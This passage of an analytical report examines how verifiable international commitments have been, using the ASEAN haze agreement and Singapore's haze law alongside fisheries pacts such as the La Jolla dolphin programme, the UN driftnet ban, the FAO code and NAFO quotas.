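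Analysts can disagree widely even about burn scars. Indonesia's government reported 202,000 hectares burned by the end of July 2026 and then published no update for months. The Indonesian environmental group Auriga counted more than 637,000 hectares from January to August, while Nusantara Atlas, a deforestation monitoring site, put the figure at nearly 900,000. In late 2019 its founder, David Gaveau, published an estimate of that year's burned area that was far above the official one. Indonesia deported him weeks later, citing a visa violation.

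Satellites can locate a burn scar, but identifying who holds the land requires a map of concessions, the areas that a government licenses to companies for growing oil palm or trees for pulp. In 2013 ASEAN's leaders approved a system, built by Singapore, that would overlay concession maps on the satellite data. The governments agreed to share the maps only with one another, but Indonesia and Malaysia then withheld theirs, citing domestic legal limits on releasing them. In 2017 Indonesia's Supreme Court ordered the land ministry to give plantation data to the campaign group Forest Watch Indonesia, but the ministry continued to withhold it.

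Besides the secrecy, different Indonesian agencies held maps that contradicted one another, and companies and villages sometimes claimed the same land. ASEAN's *Executive Summary of the Final Review of the Roadmap* (2022) praises Indonesia's One Map Policy, an attempt to reconcile these records, and says that unclear land rights remain a problem in many member states.

By 2026 outside groups could match many burn scars to concessions. AsiaOne's *Thousands of hectares burnt on land owned by listed Indonesian firms* (2026) describes an analysis by Nusantara Atlas and the campaign group Rainforest Action Network. The analysis found more than 14,600 burned hectares in the pulpwood concession of PT Bumi Mekar Hijau, which supplies only Asia Pulp & Paper. It also found 3,742 in an oil palm concession run by First Resources, a company listed in Singapore, and 4,473 in one run by Bumitama Agri. It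 did not establish how the fires started. First Resources told the campaigners that it had a zero-burning policy, Bumitama said investigations were continuing, and Asia Pulp & Paper said it was unable to comment.

A company whose land burned may have lit the fire, failed to stop it, or suffered from a fire that spread from a neighbour's land. The campaigners reply that who lit the fire matters less than who drained the peat, since draining it made a large fire likely. That is a reasonable basis for a duty to prevent fires, and drainage is fairly easy to check because satellite images show the canals. The argument is weaker as proof that a company committed arson.

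Grace Fu, Singapore's environment minister, said in October 2026 that her officials still had to work out how the firms they had identified were related to their owners, suppliers and other companies. Ng (2026) adds in *NEA has sent legal notices to 7 companies under haze law* that some of the necessary information is outside Singapore's jurisdiction.

A case can yield little even when investigators have a company's name and a map, as happened with Bumi Mekar Hijau. Indonesia's environment ministry sued the company for 7.8 trillion rupiah over fires in 2014. A court in Palembang rejected the claim in December 2015. An appeal court reversed that ruling in 2016 but awarded only 78.5 billion rupiah, about 1 per cent of the amount sought. Singapore also sent the company legal notices in 2015 and 2026.

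This matters for the detection formula because deterrence depends on q, the chance that a violator loses something. Suppose, using invented numbers, that satellites detect every fire, and that the ground check, the map, the search for an owner and the prosecution each succeed half the time. A fire then has a one in sixteen chance, or about 6 per cent, of ending in a penalty. Deterrence required 11 per cent even in the most favourable case in the earlier table. Better satellites would not raise the chance of a penalty, because this example already assumes that they detect every fire.

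### Singapore's law on foreign fires

Singapore tried to fix the later steps on its own. Its Transboundary Haze Pollution Act of 2014 applies to companies that cause or condone fires abroad if the smoke pollutes Singapore. The government can use it when the national air quality index stays in the unhealthy range, above 100, for at least 24 hours. If satellite and weather data show a fire on a company's land and wind carrying smoke towards Singapore, a court may presume that the fire contributed to the haze unless the company proves otherwise. The original maximum fine was S$2 million.

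In 2015 Singapore's National Environment Agency sent notices to six Indonesian companies, telling them to put out fires, stop burning and submit plans to prevent more fires. Indonesia protested in 2016 when the agency obtained a court warrant against a director of one company, who had not attended an interview. Ng reports that three of the six companies received new notices in October 2026, that their earlier cases were still open and that nobody had paid a fine.

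Customers acted faster than the courts. In October 2015, several large Singapore retailers stopped selling Asia Pulp & Paper's products after the agency asked the company for information about its suppliers. The company lost sales without anyone having to prove who lit a fire. This is a rough kind of enforcement, because a company can lose business on suspicion alone.

Singapore began using its haze law again in 2026, when it had twelve consecutive days of unhealthy air from 5 October, its longest stretch since 2015. That month the National Environment Agency (NEA) sent notices to seven companies in Sumatra. AsiaOne's *NEA issues notices to 10 Singapore-registered companies in haze probe* (2026) reports that it then sent notices to ten firms registered in Singapore, which had to supply details about their corporate structures and their land. Although the agency had excellent satellite images,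 it was still asking the companies under investigation where their concessions were. *NEA issues legal notices under haze law to 10 Singapore-based companies* (Hamzah and Begum, 2026) reports that a representative who ignored such a notice risked a fine of up to S$5,000, a month in jail or both. The jail term may worry an executive, but the fine is far smaller than the penalty for causing haze, so a guilty company might do better to withhold the information.

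On 4 November, Singapore's Parliament raised the maximum fine to S$20 million and allowed curbs on business dealings with offenders (CNA, *As it happened*, 2026). The government can now act before the smoke arrives. Experts quoted in *Singapore’s stronger haze law could make non-compliant companies ‘corporate pariahs’* (Begum, 2026) thought this significant and expected the law to make companies audit their supply chains. *Singapore eyes tenfold haze fines, supplier and bank curbs* (Eco-Business) reports that the bill also provides for private assessors, paid by the companies. These assessors could bring expertise the agency lacks, but they have a reason to be lenient if they want repeat business.

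Fu called the stronger law "not a silver bullet". The curbs may prove more useful than the fine, because Singapore's courts can reach a Singapore bank or paper buyer but often cannot reach a plantation in Sumatra. Eco-Business also reported that the changes would apply to the 2026 fires. It probably meant the curbs, since the MP Eileen Chong noted in Parliament that the heavier penalties could not apply retrospectively. She also asked why the amendments had taken ten years, according to CNA's *Eileen Chong on Transboundary Haze Pollution (Amendment) Bill* (2026).

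### Three indicators and a generous review

ASEAN's members chose three indicators for the first roadmap:

1. more days with good or moderate air quality
2. fewer hotspots, with numbers below those that trigger the second alert level
3. a smaller area affected by haze that crosses borders

All three use evidence that outsiders could collect, and the deadline was 2020. But only the second has anything like a numerical limit, and none names a country. If the smoke-covered area grew, the region would have missed its target, but no particular government would have broken a promise. A wet year would also improve all three, whatever governments did.

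The air quality indicator was also flawed because members used different standards, and some left out PM2.5, the particles less than 2.5 micrometres across that make up much of the smoke and lodge deep in the lungs. Several areas had too few reliable monitoring stations. Two countries with the same air quality could therefore report different numbers of good days.

The final review covered 2016 to 2020 and rated 31 measures of progress, such as the area of burned peatland and the number of awareness campaigns. Four scored "high", seventeen "moderate", one "low to moderate" and nine "low". The four high scores were for passing enough laws, holding many activities, communicating well with the public and carrying out preventive measures. Early international help with fires scored "low", as did expanding the area of peatland managed without burning.

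These ratings are weak evidence about fires. The reviewers relied on documents supplied mainly by ASEAN officials, along with questionnaires, interviews and group discussions, and they used guidelines that the member states had approved in advance. They worked entirely online because of the pandemic, had no mid-term review to build on, and acknowledged gaps in the data. Their executive summary gives no before-and-after figure for any of the three indicators, although satellites collected hotspot data throughout.

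The reviewers identified the main fault and recommended specific targets and quantifiable measures for the next roadmap, but the members took only part of this advice. ASEAN (2024) lists two targets for 2030. The first is "a significant and sustained reduction" in haze episodes, with no baseline or number. The second is for each country to meet its national PM2.5 target, with a view to reaching a World Health Organization interim standard. Countries can check this with instruments, but PM2.5 also comes from traffic, factories and other countries' fires. Singapore could miss its target because of smoke from Sumatra, and Indonesia could move closer to its own by cleaning up Jakarta's traffic. The actions in the roadmap are also subject to each member's "capacities, priorities and circumstances".

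### Fires, smoke and deaths since 1997

The table compares four bad seasons. Its figures come from different methods and are only a rough guide to which season was worst.

| Season | Land burned in Indonesia | Air pollution | Deaths and illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–98 | About 9.7 million hectares | Malaysia's index passed 800 in Sarawak | About 15,600 child, infant and fetal deaths in Indonesia |
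| 2015 | 2.6 million hectares | Singapore's index passed 300; 15 days in a row of unhealthy air | Estimates from about 11,900 to 100,300 deaths |
| 2019 | 1.65 million hectares | Singapore's air became unhealthy for the first time in three years | More than 900,000 respiratory infections in Indonesia |
| 2026, to October | 2.88 million hectares | Indonesia's index passed 1,000 in parts of Borneo and Sumatra | 283,270 respiratory cases in seven Indonesian provinces by 13 October |

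The Asian Development Bank and Indonesia's planning agency estimated the burned area for 1997–98. The figures for 2015 and 2019 are official, and the one for 2026 comes from Nusantara Atlas. These figures depend heavily on method. Using sharper images, Gaveau and colleagues estimated in a 2021 paper that 3.11 million hectares burned in 2019, almost twice the official total.

Haze deaths have to be estimated, because smoke mostly kills people through heart and lung disease, which has other causes too. The economist Seema Jayachandran estimated the 1997 figure by looking for children missing from Indonesia's 2000 census in the places and months with the heaviest smoke. For 2015, Koplitz and colleagues modelled the smoke over Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore, applied death rates from studies of long-term exposure and estimated 100,300 deaths. Crippa and colleagues included only deaths from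 short-term exposure and estimated 11,880. Indonesian officials had reported about twenty deaths. The cases of illness in the last two rows come from health service reports and can't be compared with modelled deaths.

The 2026 figures are also incomplete. Gaveau told AFP that his total was conservative because smoke had hidden some burn scars, according to The Straits Times' *Indonesia fires burned through nearly 2.9 million ha* (2026). That total already exceeded his site's figure for all of 2019. Comparing it with 2015 is harder because the satellite images available then were different.

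### Treaty, domestic policy or rain?

Between the bad seasons, the area burned fell steeply, from 2.6 million hectares in 2015 to about 440,000 in 2016 and 165,000 in 2017, according to official figures. After 2019, it stayed below 400,000 hectares a year until 2022. A government could present either period as a success for the agreement, which Indonesia had only just joined when the first period began.

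Rain explains much of both declines. El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, dries out Indonesia, while its opposite, La Niña, brings rain. La Niña conditions lasted for most of 2020 to 2022. Fires also increase disproportionately in drought, because wet peat hardly burns but dry peat can burn for weeks. Field and colleagues found in 2016 that this sharp response to drought had persisted through the 2015 season, thirteen years after the treaty was signed.

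Indonesian policy probably helped as well. After the 2015 fires, President Joko Widodo created an agency to restore more than two million hectares of peatland, and he threatened to dismiss local police and military commanders who let fires spread. In 2019 he made permanent a freeze on new licences to clear primary forest and peat. These measures can't account for the whole drop in 2016, when the agency had barely started work. The best evidence that they helped comes from 2023, when the official burned area was about 1.16 million hectares, less than half the 2015 total, despite a strong El Niño.

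In the first nine months of 2026, fires damaged 35 per cent more land than in the same months of 2019, by Nusantara Atlas's count. The 2019 drought owed more to unusual Indian Ocean temperatures than to El Niño, so the two years are not perfectly comparable, and a more severe drought in 2026 could explain the difference. But policy may also have weakened. In a June report, the Singapore Institute of International Affairs warned of severe haze and blamed Indonesian budget cuts and biofuel demand as well as El Niño, according to CNA's *High risk of severe haze for rest of 2026* (2026).

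The agreement hardly changed between 2023 and 2026, so it can't explain why one El Niño year was so much worse than the other. It might still have reduced burning in both years. To test that, researchers would have to compare fires at the same level of drought before and after Indonesia joined, and separate the treaty's effect from that of domestic measures that began within a year of Indonesia joining. There have been so few severe droughts that even a careful study might not be able to do this. On the evidence so far, the weather explains most of the variation, Indonesian policy explains some of it, and the agreement's effect is too small or too indirect to detect.

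### Non-interference, and the case for the agreement

Critics blame ASEAN's norm of non-interference, under which members do not judge one another's internal affairs. The political scientist Helena Varkkey argues that the norm suits well-connected plantation companies. Malaysian and Singaporean firms own many of the plantations in Indonesia, so the governments downwind also had businesses to protect. *Breathing poison* (Hamzah, 2026), an opinion piece published in November, called for real financing, cooperation and accountability in place of regional promises. Experts interviewed for CNA's *Malaysia wants ASEAN to rethink its haze pact* (2026) doubted that the region could be haze-free by 2030 without stronger enforcement.

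Non-interference is only part of the explanation. Indonesia's own ministry needed nobody's permission to investigate, yet it recovered very little from Bumi Mekar Hijau. An ASEAN inspector with full access would have had to rely on the same muddled maps and courts.

Sok and colleagues, who wrote with help from ASEAN's secretariat, credit the agreement with closer cooperation, a strategy for managing peatland, an investment framework and the second roadmap. Most of these are plans or documents, which don't show that smoke decreased. The case for the monitoring is stronger. The 2022 review found that early fire detection worked from the regional level down to the ground. Warnings also let schools close and governments prepare masks, which can reduce illness even if the fires keep burning. Singapore could not have issued its legal notices without satellite and weather data. But the treaty deserves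 only part of the credit, because the regional centre was already operating in 1993 and much of the data comes from American satellites that would have been in orbit without the treaty.

The slowest part of the agreement has been its coordinating centre. The 2002 text called for one, and ASEAN's secretariat has filled in ever since. The first roadmap scheduled the centre to open in 2016 and be fully operating by 2018. The review found members still divided over whether it should take over the Singapore centre's work, avoid duplicating it, or open first and settle the question later. ASEAN formally introduced the centre in 2023, and by late 2024 seven members had signed an agreement to establish it. In November 2026 Indonesia, the intended host, was pressing the others to ratify (Tanamal, *Indonesia seeks stronger haze response ahead of ASEAN Summit*, 2026), and Singapore had said it would.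 The establishment agreement takes effect 60 days after the sixth ratification (EconoTimes, *ASEAN Leaders Discuss Business Activity Linked to Fire-Related Haze*, 2026), and by the middle of that month it did not yet have six.

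## When did fisheries pacts produce promises that observers could verify?

Fisheries pacts got the best results when the parties limited something an outsider could see or count, and when somebody had the means to check. In the 1990s, tuna-fishing countries in the eastern Pacific put an observer on every large boat and gave each boat its own limit on the number of dolphins it could kill. Violations could therefore be traced to a particular boat, whereas satellites over Sumatra could detect a fire but seldom identify the person responsible. The tuna agreement was voluntary, and dolphin deaths fell by more than three quarters in its first full year. Other fisheries pacts did much worse, including a legally binding one in the north-west Atlantic. American trade pressure also contributed to both of the main successes.

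### A limit for every boat

In the eastern Pacific, schools of large yellowfin tuna often swim beneath herds of dolphins. From around 1960, crews used the dolphins to find the tuna. They chased a herd with speedboats and surrounded it with a purse seine, a wall of netting that draws shut at the bottom. Crews call each use of the net a "set". Many dolphins became tangled in the net and drowned.

A careful crew can free nearly all the trapped dolphins with a manoeuvre called backdown. Once the net is partly hauled in, the boat reverses and pulls the net's far edge underwater so that the dolphins can escape over it. Dolphins die when the gear breaks, when the net collapses or billows over them, or when the crew traps too large a herd, and a captain has some control over all of these.

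The fishing countries adopted the La Jolla Agreement in 1992. It worked in four steps:

1. The governments set a yearly cap on dolphin deaths for the whole fleet and divided it among the boats that planned to fish on dolphins.
2. An observer sailed on every trip by a boat able to carry more than about 363 tonnes of fish, and counted the dead dolphins.
3. A boat that reached its own limit had to stop setting its net around dolphins for the rest of the year.
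4. An International Review Panel examined possible violations and reported them to the government whose flag the boat flew, which had to tell the panel what it had done about them. Environmental groups and the tuna industry had seats on the panel alongside governments.

The Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission (IATTC), an intergovernmental body that already studied the fishery, ran the programme. Some countries placed their own observers on up to half of their vessels' trips. These observers might have been tempted to undercount, but the commission's staff covered the other trips, so it could compare the two sets of figures.

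Covering every trip was important because crews might behave better when observed. The National Academies' *Dolphins and the Tuna Industry* (1992) found little evidence that they did, but noted that only full coverage could rule this out. Full coverage also let the commission count dolphin deaths instead of estimating them. In earlier years it had multiplied the average deaths per observed set by the total number of sets.

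The observers brought the chance of detection, q in the detection formula, close to 1. Each offending boat received its own penalty within the same season. A fleet-wide cap would have worked less well without the individual limits, because each captain would have had a reason to use up the allowance before the others did.

### Falling caps and falling deaths

The table sets the caps in the 1992 schedule beside the deaths recorded in the IATTC's *Report on the International Dolphin Conservation Program* (2003).

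| Year | Cap in the 1992 schedule | Dolphin deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | None | 132,169 |
| 1987 | None | 98,882 |
| 1988 | None | 81,129 |
| 1989 | None | 98,451 |
| 1990 | None | 53,874 |
| 1991 | None | 27,127 |
| 1992 | None | 15,539 |
| 1993 | 19,500 | 3,601 |
| 1994 | 15,500 | 4,096 |
| 1995 | 12,000 | 3,274 |
| 1996 | 9,000 | 2,547 |
| 1997 | 7,500 | 3,005 |
| 1998 | 6,500 | 1,877 |
| 1999 | 5,000 | 1,348 |

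The caps on dolphin deaths were loose. Deaths in 1992 were already below the 1993 cap, so the fleet could have killed more dolphins than the year before and still complied. Deaths never exceeded about 40 per cent of the scheduled cap in any later year, even though the governments lowered the 1994 cap to 9,300 when they saw how well the first year was going. Judged by its caps alone, La Jolla would support the objection that states comply with what they find easy.

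The individual boat limits probably help explain why dolphin deaths fell so far below the overall cap, which was too loose to explain the drop. One bad set of the net can kill dozens of dolphins, so a captain who wanted to keep fishing until December had to stay well below the boat's limit. By 2002 the average limit was about 54 dolphins per boat, and the boats that used their limits killed an average of 19.

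### Embargoes, labels and better seamanship

Dolphin deaths had begun to fall long before 1992. A US government fact sheet, *Historical Events in Reducing Dolphin Mortality*, puts them at over 350,000 a year in the 1970s, when American boats dominated the fishery. They fell after Congress passed the Marine Mammal Protection Act in 1972 and rose again in the 1980s as foreign fleets grew. Between 1989 and 1992 they dropped by an average of 46 per cent a year.

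If that trend had continued, about 8,400 dolphins would have died in 1993, 4,500 in 1994 and 2,500 in 1995. Actual deaths were less than half the projection in 1993, slightly below it in 1994 and above it in 1995. This comparison probably understates the agreement's effect, since the easiest improvements usually come first and some crews may have changed their methods in 1992 in anticipation of limits. Still, it suggests that the agreement directly prevented thousands of dolphin deaths a year, rather than the hundred thousand or more that a comparison with 1986 would imply.

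American law and American canners both put pressure on tuna fleets during the steep fall. Congress had tied foreign fleets' access to the US tuna market to how many dolphins they killed, and from 1990 the United States banned tuna from Mexico and other countries that did not meet its standard. Also in 1990, the largest American canners stopped buying tuna from boats that encircled dolphins and began selling their tuna as "dolphin-safe".

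Earth Island Institute, which campaigned for the label, credits it with a dramatic reduction in dolphin deaths. A rebuttal, *Comments on Earth Island Institute's Statement*, proposes a test. Total deaths equal the number of sets around dolphins times the average deaths per set. If the label had worked by persuading crews to leave dolphins alone, the number of sets should have fallen sharply.

Dolphin deaths fell because fewer dolphins died in each set. Crews still made 12,433 sets around dolphins in 2002, but these killed an average of only 0.12 dolphins each. At that rate, crews would have needed more than a million sets to kill as many dolphins as they did in 1986. The IATTC also found that the share of sets in which no dolphin died rose from 38 per cent in 1986 to 73 per cent in 1992 and 94 per cent in 2002.

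The label gave crews little reason to release dolphins more carefully, because a boat that encircled dolphins could not sell its catch as dolphin-safe even if it released every one alive. The import standard did reward careful release, because it depended on the number killed. According to the National Marine Fisheries Service's *Report on the First Annual Meeting*, American reviewers at a 1989 meeting found that foreign fleets had made substantial progress but might need more time to meet the standard.

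The rebuttal also says the embargoes had little effect. That seems too strong, given that dolphin deaths roughly halved each year while the embargoes were spreading. American pressure probably caused much of the fall before 1993 and made the fishing countries want an agreement. The agreement itself held each captain responsible and kept deaths low when fishing increased. In 2002 the number of sets around dolphins rose by 26 per cent, but deaths fell by 29 per cent.

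The count has an important gap because observers see only the dolphins that die in or near the net. They can't tell how many calves lose their mothers in the chase. For well over a decade, nobody regularly surveyed the dolphin populations to see whether they were recovering.

### The price of a treaty

The voluntary La Jolla programme became binding in stages. In the 1995 Declaration of Panama, twelve countries agreed to limit dolphin deaths to 5,000 a year and bring them close to zero over time. The U.S. House of Representatives then took up a bill that defined the programme in American law as the declaration would formalise it. The resulting 1997 act offered to lift the embargoes on countries that joined a binding version. Governments signed that version, the Agreement on the International Dolphin Conservation Program, in May 1998, and it took effect in February 1999. The Latin American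 fleets accepted a legal obligation largely in return for access to the American market. They did not also get the dolphin-safe label, because American courts blocked the government's attempt to allow it on tuna from sets in which no dolphin died.

By the time the treaty took effect, dolphin deaths had already fallen to under 2,000 a year, and they stayed at about that level. The treaty added separate caps for each dolphin population, records to separate tuna caught with and without dolphin deaths, and a register of qualified captains. It also made leaving harder for governments.

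Some gaps remained even after the commitments became legally binding. In 2002 observers covered 99.3 per cent of trips. One boat made six trips without an observer, five of them under the Bolivian flag, and its managers refused to cooperate even though the Bolivian government repeatedly told them that they had to. The treaty also required boats at sea to send weekly reports of deaths, but the IATTC was receiving only about half of them.

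### The driftnet ban

The second success concerned large driftnets and needed no observers on board. A large driftnet is a curtain of mesh that hangs from floats and can stretch for 48 kilometres or more. It catches squid, salmon and tuna, but also other animals that swim into it, including seabirds, turtles and whales. By 1989 more than a thousand vessels were using these nets on the high seas, the waters outside any country's fishing zone.

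The General Assembly's *United Nations Resolution 44/225 On Large-Scale Pelagic Driftnet Fishing* (1989) recommended a halt to such fishing by June 1992. But it left a large loophole, because a region could avoid the halt if the countries concerned adopted effective conservation measures based on sound joint analysis. Those countries could have argued for years about which measures were effective.

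In December 1991 the United Nations General Assembly (1991) adopted resolution 46/215 without a vote, which removed the loophole. Countries were to halve their driftnet fishing by the end of June 1992 and stop it on all high seas by the end of that year. The resolution also reversed the burden of proof. It noted that scientists who had reviewed the data had not concluded that the nets did no serious harm, and treated that as grounds for a ban.

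General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, so this one did not legally bind any country. It also did not define how long a net had to be to count as "large-scale", although a South Pacific treaty and American law both set the threshold at about 2.5 kilometres. The Assembly appointed no inspectors and only asked governments and private organisations to report violations to the Secretary-General.

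A total ban is much easier to check than a quota because nobody has to measure a catch. A patrol aircraft can spot a driftnet by its line of floats, and a vessel has no legitimate reason to carry one on the high seas.

The United States turned the recommendation into a threat in November 1992, eight weeks before the deadline. The National Marine Fisheries Service's *U.S. Actions Taken on Foreign Large-Scale High Seas Driftnet Fishing* (2016) sets out the steps:

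1. The commerce secretary identifies a country whose vessels or citizens use large driftnets on the high seas, and its driftnet vessels lose access to American ports.
2. Within 30 days, the president opens talks to end the fishing immediately.
3. If the talks have not succeeded after 90 days, the president must ban imports of the country's fish, fish products and sport fishing equipment. The ban must be in place within another 45 days.
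4. If the country has not stopped after six months, or if it retaliates, the president may extend the ban to other products.

Most of these steps are compulsory, which made the threat more believable. A president had little discretion to spare an ally, and in the late 1990s the government twice identified Italy, a NATO member, after environmental groups sued. The law could also apply to Taiwan, which had one of the largest driftnet fleets but no seat at the United Nations.

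Patrols by North Pacific countries give a rough idea of how well the ban held. They sighted two driftnet vessels in 2000, 98 in 2006 and 24 in 2008. From 2009 to 2016 they sighted at most three a year. Some of these were repeat sightings of the same vessel. Even the peak was small compared with the old fleet of over a thousand vessels, though that figure covered every ocean.

The peak is also hard to interpret. Before 2005 the patrols mostly took place in summer. Then Japan began to patrol the far north-west of the area in autumn, and sightings jumped. The National Marine Fisheries Service could not tell whether illegal fishing had increased or the patrols had found a fishery that had existed for years. It also thought the illegal fleet had probably learned to avoid detection. A low count means little unless the patrols search the right places at the right time. By 2016 the patrols were at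 least extensive. An American cutter spent 91 days at sea and American aircraft flew for 264 hours, and between them they identified 1,260 vessels that were obeying the rules.

The ban has held less well elsewhere. Some Mediterranean fleets kept using driftnets into the 2000s, and large driftnets remained common in the Indian Ocean, which had few patrols. Still, most of a major industry shut down within about three years of the non-binding resolution, which makes it one of the deeper promises in this record. It is impossible to say how much of the decline was due to the resolution and how much to American trade law, because the fleets faced both at almost the same time.

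### Poor marks for a voluntary code

In 1995 the members of the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), the United Nations body responsible for fisheries, adopted a Code of Conduct for Responsible Fisheries. *Using questionnaires based on the Code of Conduct for Responsible Fisheries* (Caddy, 2007) describes it as a legally non-binding consensus between countries on what a good management system looks like. The code covers nearly every aspect of fishing, from fleet size to lost nets.

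The FAO monitors the Code mainly by asking governments how well they are implementing it. In the 2011 survey, the European Union answered nearly all the questions on behalf of its members (FAO 2012), so an outsider could not have learned from those answers whether Denmark was doing better than Spain.

In *Safe Conduct?* (2008), Pitcher, Kalikoski and colleagues tried to measure compliance with the Code from outside. They studied 53 countries that together landed over 95 per cent of the world's marine catch. They condensed the Code's central article, on fisheries management, into 44 questions and scored each country from 0 to 10 on each, with a range of uncertainty. Their evidence came from laws, official reports, published research and local contacts. Outside experts checked most of the country reports, which the team put online and offered to correct. The team published a summary in *Nature*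 in February 2009.

Of the 44 questions, 25 dealt with intentions, such as whether a country's laws and plans followed the Code, and 19 with what happened in practice. One question about intentions was whether managers set a "limit reference point", a level of fish stocks so low that reaching it triggers emergency action. More than half of the countries scored 2 or less on that question.

No country reached 70 per cent overall, the threshold for "good". Only six came within range of 60 per cent: Norway, the United States, Canada, Australia, Iceland and Namibia. Another 28 scored below 40 per cent, which the team counted as a fail. Common Dreams' *World's major fishing nations failing sustainability* (2009) reports that these 28 landed more than 40 per cent of the world's catch. Countries scored about 8 points lower on average for practice than for intentions. Over 90 per cent of countries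 were failing to deal with fleets too large for the fish available.

These scores do not show what the Code achieved. They cover only a few years around 2005, with no earlier scores for comparison, so a country could have improved a great deal and still failed. They also correlate with general measures of good government, such as the World Bank's governance indicators and Transparency International's corruption index, and a well-run country would probably manage its fisheries fairly well without the Code. WWF, a conservation group that campaigns on overfishing, sponsored the work by Pitcher and colleagues, and one of its staff was a co-author, although their open method makes it easy for a critic to dispute a score.

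The *Nature* commentary concluded that it may be time to make the central article legally binding. It also recommended aid for poor countries that want to comply but lack the resources, according to Legal Planet's *Irresponsible fisheries* (2009). The case for aid looks stronger than the case for a treaty. Ecuador was among the 28 countries that failed, yet observers sailed on all 229 trips that its large tuna boats made in 2002. Its government could do well when the task was narrow, others helped pay for and run the checks, and its exporters had something to lose.

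The Code became checkable in one indirect way, when the Marine Stewardship Council, a private body that certifies seafood, based its standard on it. A fishery that wants the council's label has to let independent assessors examine its records against specific criteria, which the Code did not require of any government.

### Opting out of a binding quota

The Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO) shows that a treaty can do little by itself to constrain its members. NAFO is based on a treaty, sets catch limits in tonnes, and lets members inspect one another's vessels at sea. But under its objection procedure, a member that formally objected to a limit within a set time was not bound by it.

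The European Community lodged some 48 objections between 1985 and 1991, according to Franckx, Van den Bossche and VanderZwaag in *Canada, the European Union and Regional Fisheries Management in the North Atlantic*. In 1986 it reported catching 21,161 tonnes of American plaice, a flatfish, against a quota of 700 tonnes. Outsiders could easily see that the catch was about thirty times the quota, but exceeding the quota was not a breach.

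The worst dispute was over Greenland halibut, also called turbot. NAFO had agreed on a total catch of 27,000 tonnes for 1995 and had to divide it. NAFO's *Report of the Special Meeting of the Fisheries Commission* (1995) records three days of argument in Brussels. Canada wanted shares based on long-term catches, which favoured it. The EU wanted them based on the previous three years, when Spanish boats had greatly expanded their fishing. A Cuban proposal that gave Canada 16,300 tonnes and the EU 3,400 passed by six votes to five, with two abstentions. The EU then objected and set itself a quota of 69 per cent of the total, or about 18,600 tonnes.

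Canada and the EU could not even agree on how much the EU had caught that month. The EU's figures implied 1,673 tonnes by 30 January. Canada multiplied the Spanish vessels' fishing days by an average catch of 4 tonnes a day and got 3,000 to 3,200 tonnes. The EU had scientific observers on board, but Canada pointed out that they had no enforcement powers.

On 9 March 1995, Canadian officers boarded the Spanish trawler *Estai* in international waters, arrested its master and seized the ship. Spain took Canada to the International Court of Justice. Canada had expected such a case and had withdrawn its consent for the court to hear disputes of this kind ten months before the arrest. The court ruled in 1998 that it had no jurisdiction.

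The seizure at sea was of doubtful legality, but it forced a settlement within six weeks. Canada repealed its rules against Spanish and Portuguese boats, and the EU's share for the year became about 19 per cent. Both sides agreed to put independent observers on every vessel fishing in the area, which brought the binding regime closer to what the voluntary tuna programme had done two years earlier.

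NAFO has since reformed the procedure. Under the current treaty, a member can still object and escape the limit, but it must explain why the limit is unlawful or discriminatory and say what it will do instead to conserve the fish. A panel can review the explanation, and a member can eventually take the dispute to a binding tribunal. In Canadian parliamentary committee hearings, transcribed on openparliament.ca, a supporter of the change argued that objectors would now have to defend themselves in public. A critic replied that a country could object, lose before the panel and object again, by which time the fishing year would be over.

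The reform also made limits harder to adopt. NAFO now decides by consensus where it can and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of the votes for and against. The halibut decision passed by six votes to five, so it would have failed under this rule.

### Southeast Asia and ships that do not broadcast

In 2007, eleven countries, including Indonesia, Thailand, Vietnam and Australia, adopted a voluntary regional plan against illegal fishing. They agreed to improve licensing, port inspections and surveillance, and to share information. They set no target for reducing illegal catches and no common way to measure them, so an outsider could not tell whether the plan was succeeding.

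The clearest improvement came from one member's own laws. In late 2014 Indonesia stopped licensing foreign-built fishing boats, banned crews from transferring catches at sea and began to sink boats it caught fishing illegally. Reniel Cabral and colleagues used vessel-tracking data and satellite images of boat lights to estimate the effect, and reported in 2018 that foreign fishing in Indonesian waters had fallen by more than 90 per cent. The regional plan was already seven years old when Indonesia introduced these measures, so it can hardly have been the main cause.

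Thailand tightened its fishing controls under pressure from the EU, which buys its fish. Since 2010 the EU has been able to warn a country that does too little about illegal fishing, and then to ban imports of its fish. It warned Thailand in 2015. Thailand then rewrote its fisheries law, required tracking devices on larger boats and began inspecting those boats as they left and entered port. The EU withdrew the warning in 2019.

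The United States has a similar system, which grew out of its driftnet law. Oceana's *NOAA’s Report Outlines Progress in Fight Against IUU Fishing* reports that, of the seven governments American officials identified in 2023, Angola, The Gambia, Taiwan and Vanuatu took corrective action, but China, Mexico and Grenada did not. Trade pressure evidently does not work on every government, and China may be the hardest case because it has the world's largest distant-water fleet and can retaliate.

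Vessel tracking now lets outsiders check some promises without anyone's permission. Most large ships carry a transmitter that broadcasts their identity and position to prevent collisions. Satellites pick up the signals, and groups such as Global Fishing Watch publish them. But a crew can switch the transmitter off, and many fishing boats don't have to carry one. Radar satellites can detect a metal hull whether or not the ship is broadcasting. Fernando Paolo and colleagues compared the two kinds of data for 2017 to 2021, and estimated in 2024 that about three quarters of the world's industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking. Many of these vessels were in South and Southeast Asia.

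Two studies published in *Science* in July 2025 applied these methods to marine protected areas. Jennifer Raynor and colleagues found very little industrial fishing in areas where the law banned it outright. Raphael Seguin and colleagues looked at coastal protected areas of all kinds, many of which allow some fishing, and found industrial fishing vessels in almost half of them. Clear bans may be easier to enforce, but governments have also tended to put the strictest reserves where few boats fished anyway.

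A ship on a radar image, like a hotspot in a peat forest, is only a lead. The image shows that a vessel was there, and its movements may suggest that it was fishing, but radar can't show what was in the net. Someone has to be on board to count dolphins or weigh halibut. An observer who stays for the whole trip also sees what happens between inspections. Some people propose that auditors work inside AI companies in much the same way.

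### How the pacts score on the five-part test

| Pact | Named party | Defined act or limit | Date | Specified evidence | Checker with access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| La Jolla Agreement | Each large boat | Number of dolphin deaths | Every calendar year | Observer's count from every trip | IATTC and a panel with outside members |
| Driftnet moratorium | All countries, none by name | Total ban, but no net length given | End of 1992 | None | None appointed; several navies and coast guards patrolled |
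| FAO Code of Conduct | All countries | Mostly general duties | None | Governments' own answers | None; academics used public records |
| Southeast Asian plan | Eleven governments | Mostly general duties | None for results | Members' own reports | The members themselves |
| NAFO halibut quota, 1995 | The EU | 3,400 tonnes | 1995 | Catch reports, which Canada disputed | Other members' inspectors; independent observers after the settlement |

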